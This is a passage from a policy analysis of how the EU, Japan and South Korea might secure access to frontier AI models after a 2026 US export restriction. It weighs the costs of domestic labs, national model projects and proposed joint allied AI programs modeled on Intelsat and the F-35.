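| EU money firmly committed to them | €1 billion | Five days |
| EFAI's private funding for one year | €160 million | Less than a day |

The schedule widens the gap. Even if OpenAI's costs stopped growing today, the company would spend about $145 billion between October 2026 and mid-2028, when the first gigafactory might open.

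This comparison is somewhat unfair to Europe. OpenAI has more than a billion users, and answering their questions takes a great deal of computing that a government laboratory would not need. The gigafactory budget would also buy chips that last for several years. A single large site would have 25 times as many chips as Mistral used to train Large 4, so European developers could do far more than they can now. However, an adjusted loss usually excludes some real costs, such as paying staff in shares.

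A laboratory that trained frontier models but mainly served European governments and companies might cost €20 billion a year. This figure is a guess, based on a little over a quarter of OpenAI's current spending, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The EU could afford it, since the sum is about a tenth of the EU's annual budget and roughly 0.1 percent of its members' combined output, the same share of national income that Britain spent on its first atomic bomb. But the EU would need agreement among its member governments, whereas Prime Minister Clement Attlee needed the agreement of only five ministers.

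### When a rival would be worth its cost

A simple rule shows what would have to be true for such a laboratory to be worth the money as insurance. A rival pays if:

*yearly chance of a cutoff × loss from a cutoff × share of the loss the rival would prevent > yearly cost of the rival*

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that Europe loses access to every American frontier model for a year. Suppose also that this would cost Europe €200 billion, about 1 percent of its output, and that a European rival would prevent 60 percent of the loss. The rival would then save an average of €6 billion a year (0.05 × €200 billion × 0.6), so it would not be worth funding at €20 billion a year.

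| Change to the first case | Average yearly saving | Worth €20 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|
| None | €6 billion | No |
| The chance of a cutoff is 20 percent | €24 billion | Yes |
| The loss is €1 trillion | €30 billion | Yes |
| The rival prevents the whole loss | €10 billion | No |

The project can break even if a cutoff is more likely or would cause a larger loss, but not through improvements to the rival alone. With the other figures unchanged, it breaks even when the yearly chance of a cutoff reaches about 17 percent, or one every six years.

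An American merger would most directly affect the chance of a year-long cutoff. Today, the US government would have to stop several companies at once to cut Europe off from the frontier, and in June it stopped only one. With a consolidated program, one decision would be enough. A year-long cutoff would still not be likely, but a European official who puts the chance at 2 percent today might reasonably put it at 10 percent or more after a merger.

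However, the table compares a rival with doing nothing, and Europe has a cheaper option. Suppose a reserve, made up of open models and enough chips to run them, costs €2 billion a year and prevents 40 percent of the loss. In the first case it saves €4 billion a year, twice its cost. The rival would cost €18 billion a year more than the reserve and prevent another 20 percent of the loss. If the chance of a cutoff is 20 percent, that extra protection is worth only €8 billion a year. The chance would have to exceed 45 percent for the rival to be the better buy.

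The result depends mainly on how much of the loss a reserve would prevent. If most of the damage came from cyberattacks, where a lagging model helps least, a reserve might prevent only 10 percent of the loss. The rival would then prevent an extra 50 percent, worth €20 billion a year at a 20 percent chance of a cutoff, which is slightly more than its extra cost. People may disagree about a European frontier developer because they disagree about how useful a second-rate model would be.

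The rule leaves out considerations both for and against funding a European rival. The rival could earn money from customers and might persuade Washington to offer better terms. Governments also buy insurance against disasters even when it costs more than the average loss. But Europe would pay for years before it had any protection, and the rival couldn't keep up if a cutoff included chips. The rule also ignores the danger to everyone, including Europeans, of having another competitor at the frontier.

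### What European experts recommend

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. It focuses on getting that access from abroad rather than building European models, because a successful European project would be so expensive. A group of independent experts, including the Nobel Prize-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, wrote it between May and September 2026. Contributors did not have to endorse all of it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, the strategy sets the target of 15 percent of world computing that Snabe later adopted. It also calls for an alliance of willing member states to use Europe's strongest positions in the AI supply chain, above all ASML's chip-printing machines, as leverage.

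The arithmetic above supports seeking access first, since a promise costs much less than a laboratory. It is less clear what would make Washington keep the promise. If it cut off access and Europe responded by halting sales of ASML's machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they had. Withholding maintenance would hurt them sooner, but American AI developers still might not run short of chips for months, while Europe would feel the loss of the models on the first day. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that Europe's main levers give it limited influence. ASML may therefore be more useful for getting a good agreement than for enforcing one.

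Negele and colleagues published their report with RAND Europe in December 2025 and released it again in May 2026. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe is not ready. They argue that, on its present course, the EU may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and losing economic and strategic influence. They want the Commission's president to order an AGI Preparedness Report, partly modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, but they do not recommend a particular laboratory or budget. The proposed report would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI while staying sovereign, how its institutions could prepare for rapid change, and what it could do for international stability.

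Another report would cost almost nothing next to a gigafactory, and it could force governments to decide what they want the computing for. The obvious objection is that Europe has no time for one. Draghi's took about a year. Snabe had planned to deliver his in March 2027 but published a first version in November because AI was moving so fast. The work of Negele and colleagues has also gone out of date quickly. Using research up to November 2025, they put European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. A year later, Large 4 scored less than half as much as the best American model on the Intelligence Index. Scores don't convert neatly into months, but the gap hardly looks small.

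Supporters of a European frontier developer say that access and leverage will always leave Europe exposed. In a 2025 speech that Open Future quotes, von der Leyen called a European AI "essential for our future independence". The seven governments behind EFAI have now put a little money into the idea. In November, European technology leaders, some of whom would presumably receive any new funding, urged the EU to act before it was too late, according to Euronews' *Europe's AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026). Snabe gives Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If he is right, Europe has until about May 2028, which is before most of the gigafactories are likely to open.

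EFAI cannot catch up with the Americans by copying them on a budget of €160 million a year, even with free computing time. It makes more sense as a bet that a small group of good researchers will find cheaper methods, and as a reason for some of them to stay in Europe. But as a non-profit it cannot offer them shares, which are a large part of what American developers pay their researchers.

A European frontier developer would also be awkward for the EU's position on safety. In September von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). The EU could fund a laboratory while asking everyone to slow down, but other governments would notice that its laboratory was behind and had the most to gain.

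Snabe's blueprint puts more weight on computing and on industries where Europe is already strong, such as health, transport, farming and robotics. Under it, Europe would build the data centers, run open models in them, and earn money by using AI well. Open Future doubts that the EU should build so far ahead of demand. It argues that by building huge centers, the EU would be assuming that European companies and researchers will need that kind of computing, and would push them toward methods that require it.

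The 15 percent target is also harder to reach than it looks. Europe now has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If world capacity only quadrupled by 2030, Europe would need 12 times its current capacity to meet the target. Hosting more American data centers could provide part of that increase, but it wouldn't give Europe much more control. Europe would also still depend on Chinese companies for the best open models.

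Even so, computing capacity is probably the best of these to buy first. The same chips could run an open model during a cutoff, or train a European one if governments later funded it. An American program short of capacity might also want to use them, although electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites.

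## Japan and South Korea: American access with a domestic reserve

Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defense, and neither has a laboratory that Washington would want to absorb as much as Google DeepMind. Both want American models and are funding domestic ones in case they lose access. In 2026, Japan got further than most allies in securing that access. Its finance minister got the US Treasury secretary to promise that the Japanese government and some companies could use Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that selected organizations use to find flaws in their own software.

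### How Japan got Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and at first gave it to a small number of mostly American organizations. Japanese officials feared that attackers would soon have a similar model, and banks run a lot of old software with flaws that such a model could find and exploit. By mid-May the Japanese government was negotiating directly with Anthropic, according to VOI's *Japan Seeks Access to Anthropic AI*, which cites Kyodo News.

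The US and Japanese finance ministries seem to have settled the question of Japanese banks' access to Mythos. On May 12, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in Tokyo with finance minister Satsuki Katayama and officials from Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho. The Americans signaled that they would look favorably on the banks' request for access, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Katayama later said Bessent had told her to expect access in about two weeks.

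On June 2 Anthropic extended access to Mythos to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. They included the Japanese government and several financial institutions, according to the Jiji story *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

Katayama said that day that the banks and Anthropic would deal with each other as private companies, and that the Japanese government was paying nothing (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). She would not name the banks, though the three that met Bessent are the obvious candidates. She also expected their software suppliers to do much of the testing, since few banks write all their own code. But she described Anthropic as private "at least in principle" and acknowledged that officials were leading the process.

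Katayama listed the Government of Japan as a participant but did not say which ministries would use the model. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the National Cybersecurity Office would work with companies on repairs. Japan counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, including electricity and water, but the government did not disclose whether any company outside finance had access.

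This was probably the closest any ally came to a working partnership in 2026. Japan asked for a model, a member of the American cabinet promised it by a rough date, and it arrived a week late. Katayama also had a good argument, because Japanese and American banks exchange a huge volume of instant payments and a weakness in Tokyo's banks could quickly cause problems in New York. It would be harder to make that argument for a Japanese hospital.

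Japan got little beyond access. It had no vote on who else could use Mythos and no claim on later versions. Katayama spoke of a commitment between two finance ministries, which is much weaker than a treaty.

### What the June order did to the arrangement

Ten days after Katayama's announcement, the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Japan had the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, and Anthropic said its other models remained available. So Japan probably kept its access, though it may barely have started using the model, since Katayama had said on June 2 that preparations were still under way.

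The order did stop Japan from moving to Mythos 5, which foreign partners were still waiting for on July 1. Bessent's promise had applied to a model that was already out of date.

The promise had also come from the Treasury, while the order came from Commerce. Support from one department gave Japan little protection against another, much as Roosevelt's promises to Churchill gave Britain little protection against Congress. A stronger agreement would cover each new version of a model and bind every department that could withdraw access. Japan could ask for both, but Washington might not want to promise a foreign bank access to a model before testing it.

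Still, Japan did better than the EU, whose offer of Mythos collapsed within days because of the order. This was partly luck, since Japan might have been in the same position if Bessent had visited Tokyo two weeks later. Japan had also obtained GPT-5.5 from OpenAI by then, so its banks were not relying on Anthropic alone.

### A Japanese model for robots

Japan's largest domestic project is Noetra, a company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The government will support it with up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.2 billion) over five years, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026). The first ¥387.3 billion is for fiscal 2026, and the rest depends on progress. The industry ministry announced the money on June 30, the day Washington lifted its order. The order can hardly have caused the project, because a consortium with 44 investors takes longer than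 18 days to assemble.

The ministry is paying for a model that will control robots, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026) reported. Japan wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). Noetra plans to get there in stages, which NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) sets out:

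- From fiscal 2026, a model that reasons and follows instructions in Japanese.
- By fiscal 2028, a model that also handles images, video and audio.
- By fiscal 2030, a model that understands physical space well enough to work in factories and other real settings.

The first stage would matter most in a cutoff, because ministries and offices could use such a model for ordinary paperwork. Noetra will have to develop it on other Japanese companies' computers. Its own center, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, should open in June 2028. That is twice as many as Mistral is installing south of Paris, but OpenAI spends $6.2 billion in about four weeks.

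Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, wants to offer the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI, according to the Taiwanese report *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (蕃新聞, 2026). This is at least plausible in robotics, because Japanese manufacturers have decades of factory data that American developers lack, but an advantage in robotics would do little for a bank that had just lost access to Mythos.

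Other Japanese measures treat Mythos mainly as a threat. *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (Sakamaki, 2026) describes Project YATA-Shield, which the government adopted in May to urge infrastructure operators, government agencies and software vendors to strengthen their defenses with advanced AI tools. On June 19 the government published a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan, six months after the original. The draft cites Claude Mythos as a reason for the growing risk of cyberattacks, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Japan Revises AI Basic Plan Six Months In*. It calls for testing frontier models' hacking abilities, probably by the Japan AI Safety Institute, and for more cooperation with foreign agencies and developers. Those tests would be useful to Washington and might earn Japan earlier access, but Britain lost access to Mythos 5 even though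 its testers had examined the model before release.

### Sakana's Fugu and the models behind it

Shortly after the order, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released Fugu Ultra, which it advertised as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* cites the restrictions on Fable and Mythos and presents the product as a blueprint for AI sovereignty.

Fugu is a language model that passes most of its work to other companies' models, which is called orchestration. The basic version chooses one model for each request. Sakana trained it by giving every model in its pool the same questions several times, averaging the scores, and teaching Fugu to favor the models that did best on each kind of question. Sakana then refined Fugu's choices on longer tasks, such as repairing software over many steps.

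Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it drafts an instruction, picks a model to carry it out, and decides which earlier answers that model receives. The customer sends one request and gets one answer back. In training, a plan scored 1 point if it led to the right answer, half a point if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 0 if the system could not read it.

Fugu Ultra scored 73.7 on SWE Bench Pro, a software engineering test, while the best model in its pool scored 69.2. The difference was only 0.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

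The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (Sakana AI, 2026) names three models in Fugu's pool, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and all three are American. Fugu would have kept working under the June order, because the order restricted none of them and Fable 5 and Mythos were never in the pool. It can also keep running if one supplier withdraws. But a consolidated program would control all three models, and the claim "without the risk of export controls" would then be false.

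Sakana said it planned to add open models and models of its own, which Fugu could still coordinate if the American ones disappeared. However, the best published Chinese models score about half as high as the leading American model on the Intelligence Index, and a gain of four or five points from orchestration would close only a little of that gap. Fugu's improvement since launch also came from its suppliers' newer models. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* credits gains of up to 7.9 points to orchestrating the latest frontier models.

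Fugu would protect Japan reasonably well if it lost access to one American company's models, but poorly if it lost access to all American models. Sakana's researchers may be more valuable to Japan than Fugu itself because they know how to get extra performance out of models they did not train, which would be useful if Japan had to rely on its domestic reserve.

### SoftBank's two interests

SoftBank Corp., the telecommunications company behind Noetra, belongs to SoftBank Group, which had invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2025. That is about five times the maximum the Japanese government may give Noetra. SoftBank and OpenAI also have a joint venture that sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses.

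The effect of an American merger on SoftBank would depend on the merger's form. If the US government bought OpenAI outright, SoftBank would receive compensation, perhaps less than it hoped. In a merged public-private company, SoftBank might receive shares, so a Japanese investor would own part of the program while the Japanese government had no rights in it. Washington could also require foreign investors to sell their shares or give up their voting rights. If officials directed OpenAI without buying it, SoftBank would keep its stake, but a ban on OpenAI's foreign sales would ruin SoftBank's plans for OpenAI in Japan.

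In most of these cases SoftBank would do better to lobby for access than to build a competitor to its own investment. Noetra's focus on robots suits SoftBank because the project can succeed without taking many customers from OpenAI. Japanese ministers should probably not count on SoftBank to lead a crash program to compete with the Americans. It might do so if Washington forced it out of OpenAI on bad terms, but a large enough loss would also leave it with less to spend at home. The other 43 investors have no such stake affecting what they want from Noetra, but many are manufacturers that want better robots and have no obvious reason to pay for a rival to GPT.

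### The case for more suppliers

Some Japanese analysts had recommended both access and a reserve before the June order. On June 4, Tanabe (2026), an analyst at the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, wrote in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* that AI might split into models for everyone and stronger models for approved users. Tanabe advised governments to secure access through diplomacy and to consider sovereign AI.

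A month later, Tanabe and Nitta (2026) drew firmer conclusions in *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界* ("The limits of AI regulation shown by the return of Fable 5"). They think the American government's main mistake was to use export controls before it had criteria for deciding when a model was too dangerous. Without such criteria, it could cut off access again whenever its policy changed. They want Japan to take part early in writing the American safety standards that may decide future cases. They also want it to buy AI from a wider range of suppliers and develop a domestic base, because having no alternative would be unacceptable. They say companies should plan for switching models much as they plan for other business interruptions.

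The advice about standards is sensible and inexpensive to follow, but the advice about suppliers would help much less if the American companies merged, because buying from several of them would then mean buying from one program.

Tanabe and Nitta also argue that cutting off American models becomes pointless as Chinese open models catch up. They compare this to encryption, which the United States treated as a weapon until similar products spread worldwide in the 1990s. If they are right, a cutoff would hurt Japan less, and Japan would have less need for a domestic frontier model. But their evidence predates October's tougher version of the Intelligence Index, on which the open models fell well behind.

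### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea chose its domestic developers through a competition. The science ministry launched the national foundation model project in June 2025, aiming to reach at least 95 percent of the leading models' performance, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry picked five teams, lent them chips, and planned to eliminate the weakest in rounds until two remained.

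| Team | Result so far | Intelligence Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | Eliminated in January | Not in this round |
| NC AI | Eliminated in January | Not in this round |
| Motif Technologies | Joined later as a replacement, eliminated in August | 47 |
| Upstage | Still competing | 37 |
| SK Telecom | Still competing | 35 |
| LG AI Research | Still competing | 31 |

The scores come from Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, and are useful mainly for comparing the Korean teams with each other. The ministry called Motif's model the best from outside the United States and China, but in October Mistral's Large 4 was given the same description with a score of 38, so the two models' scores may come from different versions of the index.

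Motif was eliminated despite having the highest benchmark score. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and expert reviews and user evaluations made up the rest. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks. Officials said Motif did worse on usability. This scoring is a reasonable way to choose a reserve, since a hospital needs a model that works with its systems and a company that supports it, but a bad way to find a laboratory that could reach the frontier.

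The contest has produced four respectable models in about a year, with little computing power. The two finalists, due in February 2027, will each get 1,000 chips for the year, a quarter of the number Mistral used to train Large 4. In August the second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the gap to the world's best models had narrowed, but by October the government had acknowledged that its original goals had become harder to reach.

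South Korea is also building a model for cyber defense. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced it in July, with a year-end deadline. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) presents it as a response to the American restrictions. The ministry plans to train existing Korean models on security data. In September it chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud, one of the teams it had eliminated in January (*Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, The Korea Herald, 2026). Specialized training should help, but it may not make up for a much weaker general model.

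### From a reserve toward a rival

In October 2026 Ryu announced a separate project to build a frontier model, with ₩4.7 trillion ($3.5 billion) of public money. The government would buy shares rather than give grants, so that the public could profit, and companies would have to match its investment. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that ₩3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data.

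That comes to about $290,000 per chip, five times what the EU expects to spend per chip on its gigafactories, including buildings and power. The Korean budget may cover much more than the chips. If it doesn't, the EU's estimate is probably far too low.

The money depends on the National Assembly passing the 2027 budget in December. The ministry could then choose a developer as early as February and start work in March, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story.

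Ryu said the companies in the contest had told officials that the frontier was out of reach unless the country pooled its resources. One option is therefore a single company combining South Korea's top developers. The argument for it is the same as for an American merger, on a smaller scale, and some of the risks are the same too. If the joint company chose a poor approach, South Korea would have fewer independent teams to fall back on, although the foundation model project will continue.

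Korean experts have doubts about running both projects. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), the management professor Lee Seong-yeob argues that companies and agencies would drop the national model as soon as a better Korean one existed. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy center at Gachon University, asks what the new project is aiming at, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The ministry aims only to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which would give South Korea a very good reserve but leave it behind the Americans.

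Officials say the release of Mythos Preview in April, two months before the order, changed their minds. They saw how far ahead the Americans were and worried about attacks. South Korea would therefore probably have wanted a better model even if Washington had never cut anyone off. The cutoff seems to have mattered more for the cyber defense model.

### What security dependence does

The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan, and its nuclear weapons protect both countries. Both also face capable hackers from North Korea and China. An ally in this position badly wants the best American models for defense, and it has good reason to avoid a dispute over AI that might affect the troop presence. It also has more to lose than most countries if the models stop working during a crisis, so it wants some AI of its own in reserve.

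South Korea faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Early in the decade Washington withdrew a division of troops, and President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons program. American officials then threatened to reconsider the alliance, and in 1976 South Korea canceled the purchase of a French plant that could have supplied plutonium. As in West Germany, the government wanted a bomb because it doubted American protection, but Washington could stop it because the country still depended on that protection.

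The United States has less reason to object to a Korean language model than to a Korean nuclear weapon, and so far it has let both countries order the chips they need. Japan and South Korea would probably keep their domestic projects at about their present size if a consolidated US program gave their banks, power companies and armed forces steady access. Noetra would build robots, and the Korean models would handle public services.

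A long cutoff from every American model would change that, especially if the United States was also withdrawing troops. Each country would then need its own AI more and have less to lose by annoying Washington. South Korea would probably move first, because it already has a frontier project and companies willing to pool their work. Japan has more money and will have more chips, but it would have to substantially repurpose a robotics consortium whose leading members include a major OpenAI investor. Both countries would still buy their chips from Nvidia, so they could build a rival only if Washington cut off the models but allowed chip sales to continue.

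## Joint programs: a share in the American one, or one built without it

Scott Bessent's promise got Japan access to a model but no say over it. Several researchers have designed programs that would also give allies shares, a say in decisions and sometimes physical control of part of the system. Other people want the allies to pool their money and chips and build a program without the United States.

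### Three designs for membership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the US government, its allies and private companies train frontier models together. He bases the partnership mainly on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies that paid more received more of the technology, a better chance at contracts and earlier deliveries. The AI partnership would start with a pilot project and spend more on each new generation of models. It could eventually absorb the private developers by getting first claim on the newest chips, and would then be a consolidated program that includes allies.

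Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a more specific draft treaty. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, calls it a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but the details make it easier to see what each side would have to give up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, outlined a looser alliance in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence and wanted close democratic allies to join the effort. A wider group of countries would receive civilian benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

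| | Allied partnership | Draft treaty | Two-tier alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies | Nine founders: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Others can buy in | The US and close democratic allies |
| Votes | None, though the US consults its partners | By shareholding, with 52 percent for the US | No voting rule |
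| Weights | On clusters in the US, perhaps with copies for licensed bodies abroad | Encrypted and divided among the founders | In the US, under tight security |
| Benefits | Access to the models, and later to used chips | Profits in proportion to investment, plus the right to buy frontier chips | Shared among members, without a formula |
| Outsiders | No advanced chips for adversaries, and unsettled terms for everyone else | Money and access for countries that do not race | Civilian uses, in return for staying out of the race |

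### Who would decide

Belfield thinks giving allies votes would risk deadlock or leave Washington outvoted, so the US government would consult its partners and then decide itself. Partners could negotiate terms before joining, object later, and withdraw if they disliked the result. But withdrawal is a threat only while the program still needs what the partner supplies. The Netherlands could use that threat as long as the program was buying chips made with Dutch machines, while Britain might lose most of its influence once its researchers had shared what they knew.

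Washington could also expel a partner. In 2019 it removed Turkey from the F-35 program for buying Russian air defense missiles, although Turkey had invested in the aircraft and Turkish factories were making parts for it.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the US would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. The project would reserve 10 percent for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23 percent to other countries and to companies. The US could win any routine vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together would hold just over that, 67 percent, so the US would need all eight other founders or some support from countries that joined later.

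A gap in the rules could remove the influence this appears to give allies, because companies could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought 22 of the 23 percent on sale, only 78 percent of the shares would carry votes. America's 52 percent stake would then be exactly two-thirds of the voting shares, enough for Washington to make every major decision alone. If the shares reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes either, companies would need to buy only 12 percent. MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes a rule that would close the gap by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The treaty text omits this rule, and an ally should insist on restoring it.

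Aschenbrenner suggests the Quebec Agreement as a model for the inner group, but Britain gave up its veto under that agreement less than five years after signing. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds his dated predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

### Who would hold the weights

Belfield would put the clusters in the United States, with American security agencies guarding them. He sees two ways for members to use the finished model. Users in member countries could send requests to a central service, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. He compares the licensed bodies to inspected nuclear power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant. The choice matters a great deal to an ally because Washington could switch off a central service, as it did in June,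 while a licensed body with its own chips could keep running the model it had.

Forethought's draft instead proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, perhaps with a method called Shamir's secret sharing. The secret, here the encryption key, is the number at which a curve crosses the vertical axis. Each founder receives one other point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so if the curve is a parabola, any three founders can recover the key, but two together learn nothing about it. A more complicated curve could require five founders, or all nine.

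Dividing the key protects only the stored copy of the weights. A data center needs the complete weights in usable form to run a model, and half of the project's computing would be in the US. In a dispute, the US could keep running the copy it had already loaded. The draft therefore gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centers. MacAskill admits that the US government might not accept this and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

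### The price of joining

Members would have to get the project's permission before training any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations. Mistral's Large 4 probably used far less than that. But one of the EU's larger gigafactories, with 100,000 chips, could reach the limit in about four months if each chip averaged a million billion calculations a second. Joining would therefore not restrict Mistral at its current scale, but it would limit Europe's ability to train a frontier model of its own. France would have particular reason to object because it is not on the list of founders.

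A country that stayed out but respected the limit and did not attack members could still buy access to the models that the project opened to outsiders, and it would receive part of the reserved 10 percent. The project would divide half of that share equally among countries and the other half by population. It would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

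For a country such as Canada, the extra benefit of being a founder would be modest, because the eight smaller founders would each hold less than 2 percent of the shares on average. They would also get to buy frontier chips and host some of the data centers, which might be worth more to them than their votes.

### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that France and West Germany found so frustrating in the 1960s, is the precedent for the draft treaty. Under *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which governments signed from August 1964, each member's votes matched its share of the costs:

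| Member | Share of votes, percent |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Comsat, the American member, could win ordinary votes alone. But fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. The Europeans together held 30.5 percent of the votes and could block these decisions if they stayed united, because Comsat could find only 8.5 points elsewhere. After 60 days without agreement, however, the extra votes needed on several of these matters fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. Washington had insisted on bringing those three countries into the talks as a counterweight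 to Europe, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). All shares shrank as more countries joined, so Comsat would soon have needed support from another member as well. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The agreement also protected the American majority. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 percent in total, so the US share could not fall below 50.6 percent.

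Besides having votes, members jointly owned Intelsat's satellites and could use inventions from its contracts in those satellites without paying royalties. Rocket technology was an exception, presumably because it was so close to missile technology. The US would probably want a similar exception for its AI program's model weights, which are what allies would want most.

Control shifted because the United States had agreed at the start to negotiate permanent terms later. The permanent treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. It capped the American vote at 40 percent however much the country used the system, and it gave members a procedure for setting up regional systems. Comsat lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. Governments privatized Intelsat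 in 2001.

According to Forethought's history, Washington accepted this because American officials wanted a quick success in the space race and control over the early technical choices. They also expected their lead to shrink, so it made sense to trade later influence for early control. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realized they lacked the technology, and took the best deal available.

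An American government might not expect its lead in AI to shrink, and the lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. A promise to renegotiate in five years would then commit it to giving up something more valuable. But the United States depends on foreign suppliers for AI chips much more than it did for satellites, so allies have a stronger bargaining position than Europe had in 1964.

Membership in Intelsat also did not stop allies from building their own systems. France and West Germany began the Symphonie satellite program less than three years after joining. Allies could react similarly to a joint AI program that gave them votes but kept all the research in California.

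### What allies could trade

No AI developer can train a frontier model without parts and machines from American allies.

| What the ally supplies | When the US would notice a halt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines for printing the most advanced chips | Slowly, since chipmakers would keep the machines they had | The machines contain American parts |
| Japanese wafers, chemicals and chipmaking tools | Probably within months, as stocks ran out | Japan relies on American troops |
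| South Korean high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed | Probably within months | South Korea relies on American troops, and the US company Micron also makes this memory |
| British researchers and model testers | Gradually | The program can hire them |

South Korea's memory may be the most useful of these in a dispute, because every new AI chip needs memory and it is already scarce. But halting supplies would also stop the chips that Japan and Europe had ordered, so South Korea would need their support first.

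Japan's restrictions on exports to South Korea show how such a threat can fail. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, and the South Korean government paid for domestic alternatives. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The United States has more money than South Korea and would surely pay for its own alternatives too, so allies could probably use this leverage effectively only once.

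Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against using these supplies as a weapon. It argues that this would invite the confrontation allies want to avoid, and that mutual dependence should lead both sides to show restraint. This seems right as long as Washington is selling its models. But in negotiations over a closed program, allies would be foolish not to mention that dependence. They could also present it as an offer, promising the program first access to new machines and memory in return for membership.

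Britain has less that it could physically withhold. Chatham House argues that the AI Security Institute gives Britain international standing that it could not have bought. The institute also runs a project with its Canadian counterpart, Amazon and Anthropic to research how to control AI, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Outside testers whom other governments trusted might be useful to a US program, especially if it wanted to convince those governments that its models were safe. But the institute's work on Anthropic's models did not win Britain an exemption in June.

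### What would make an American promise credible

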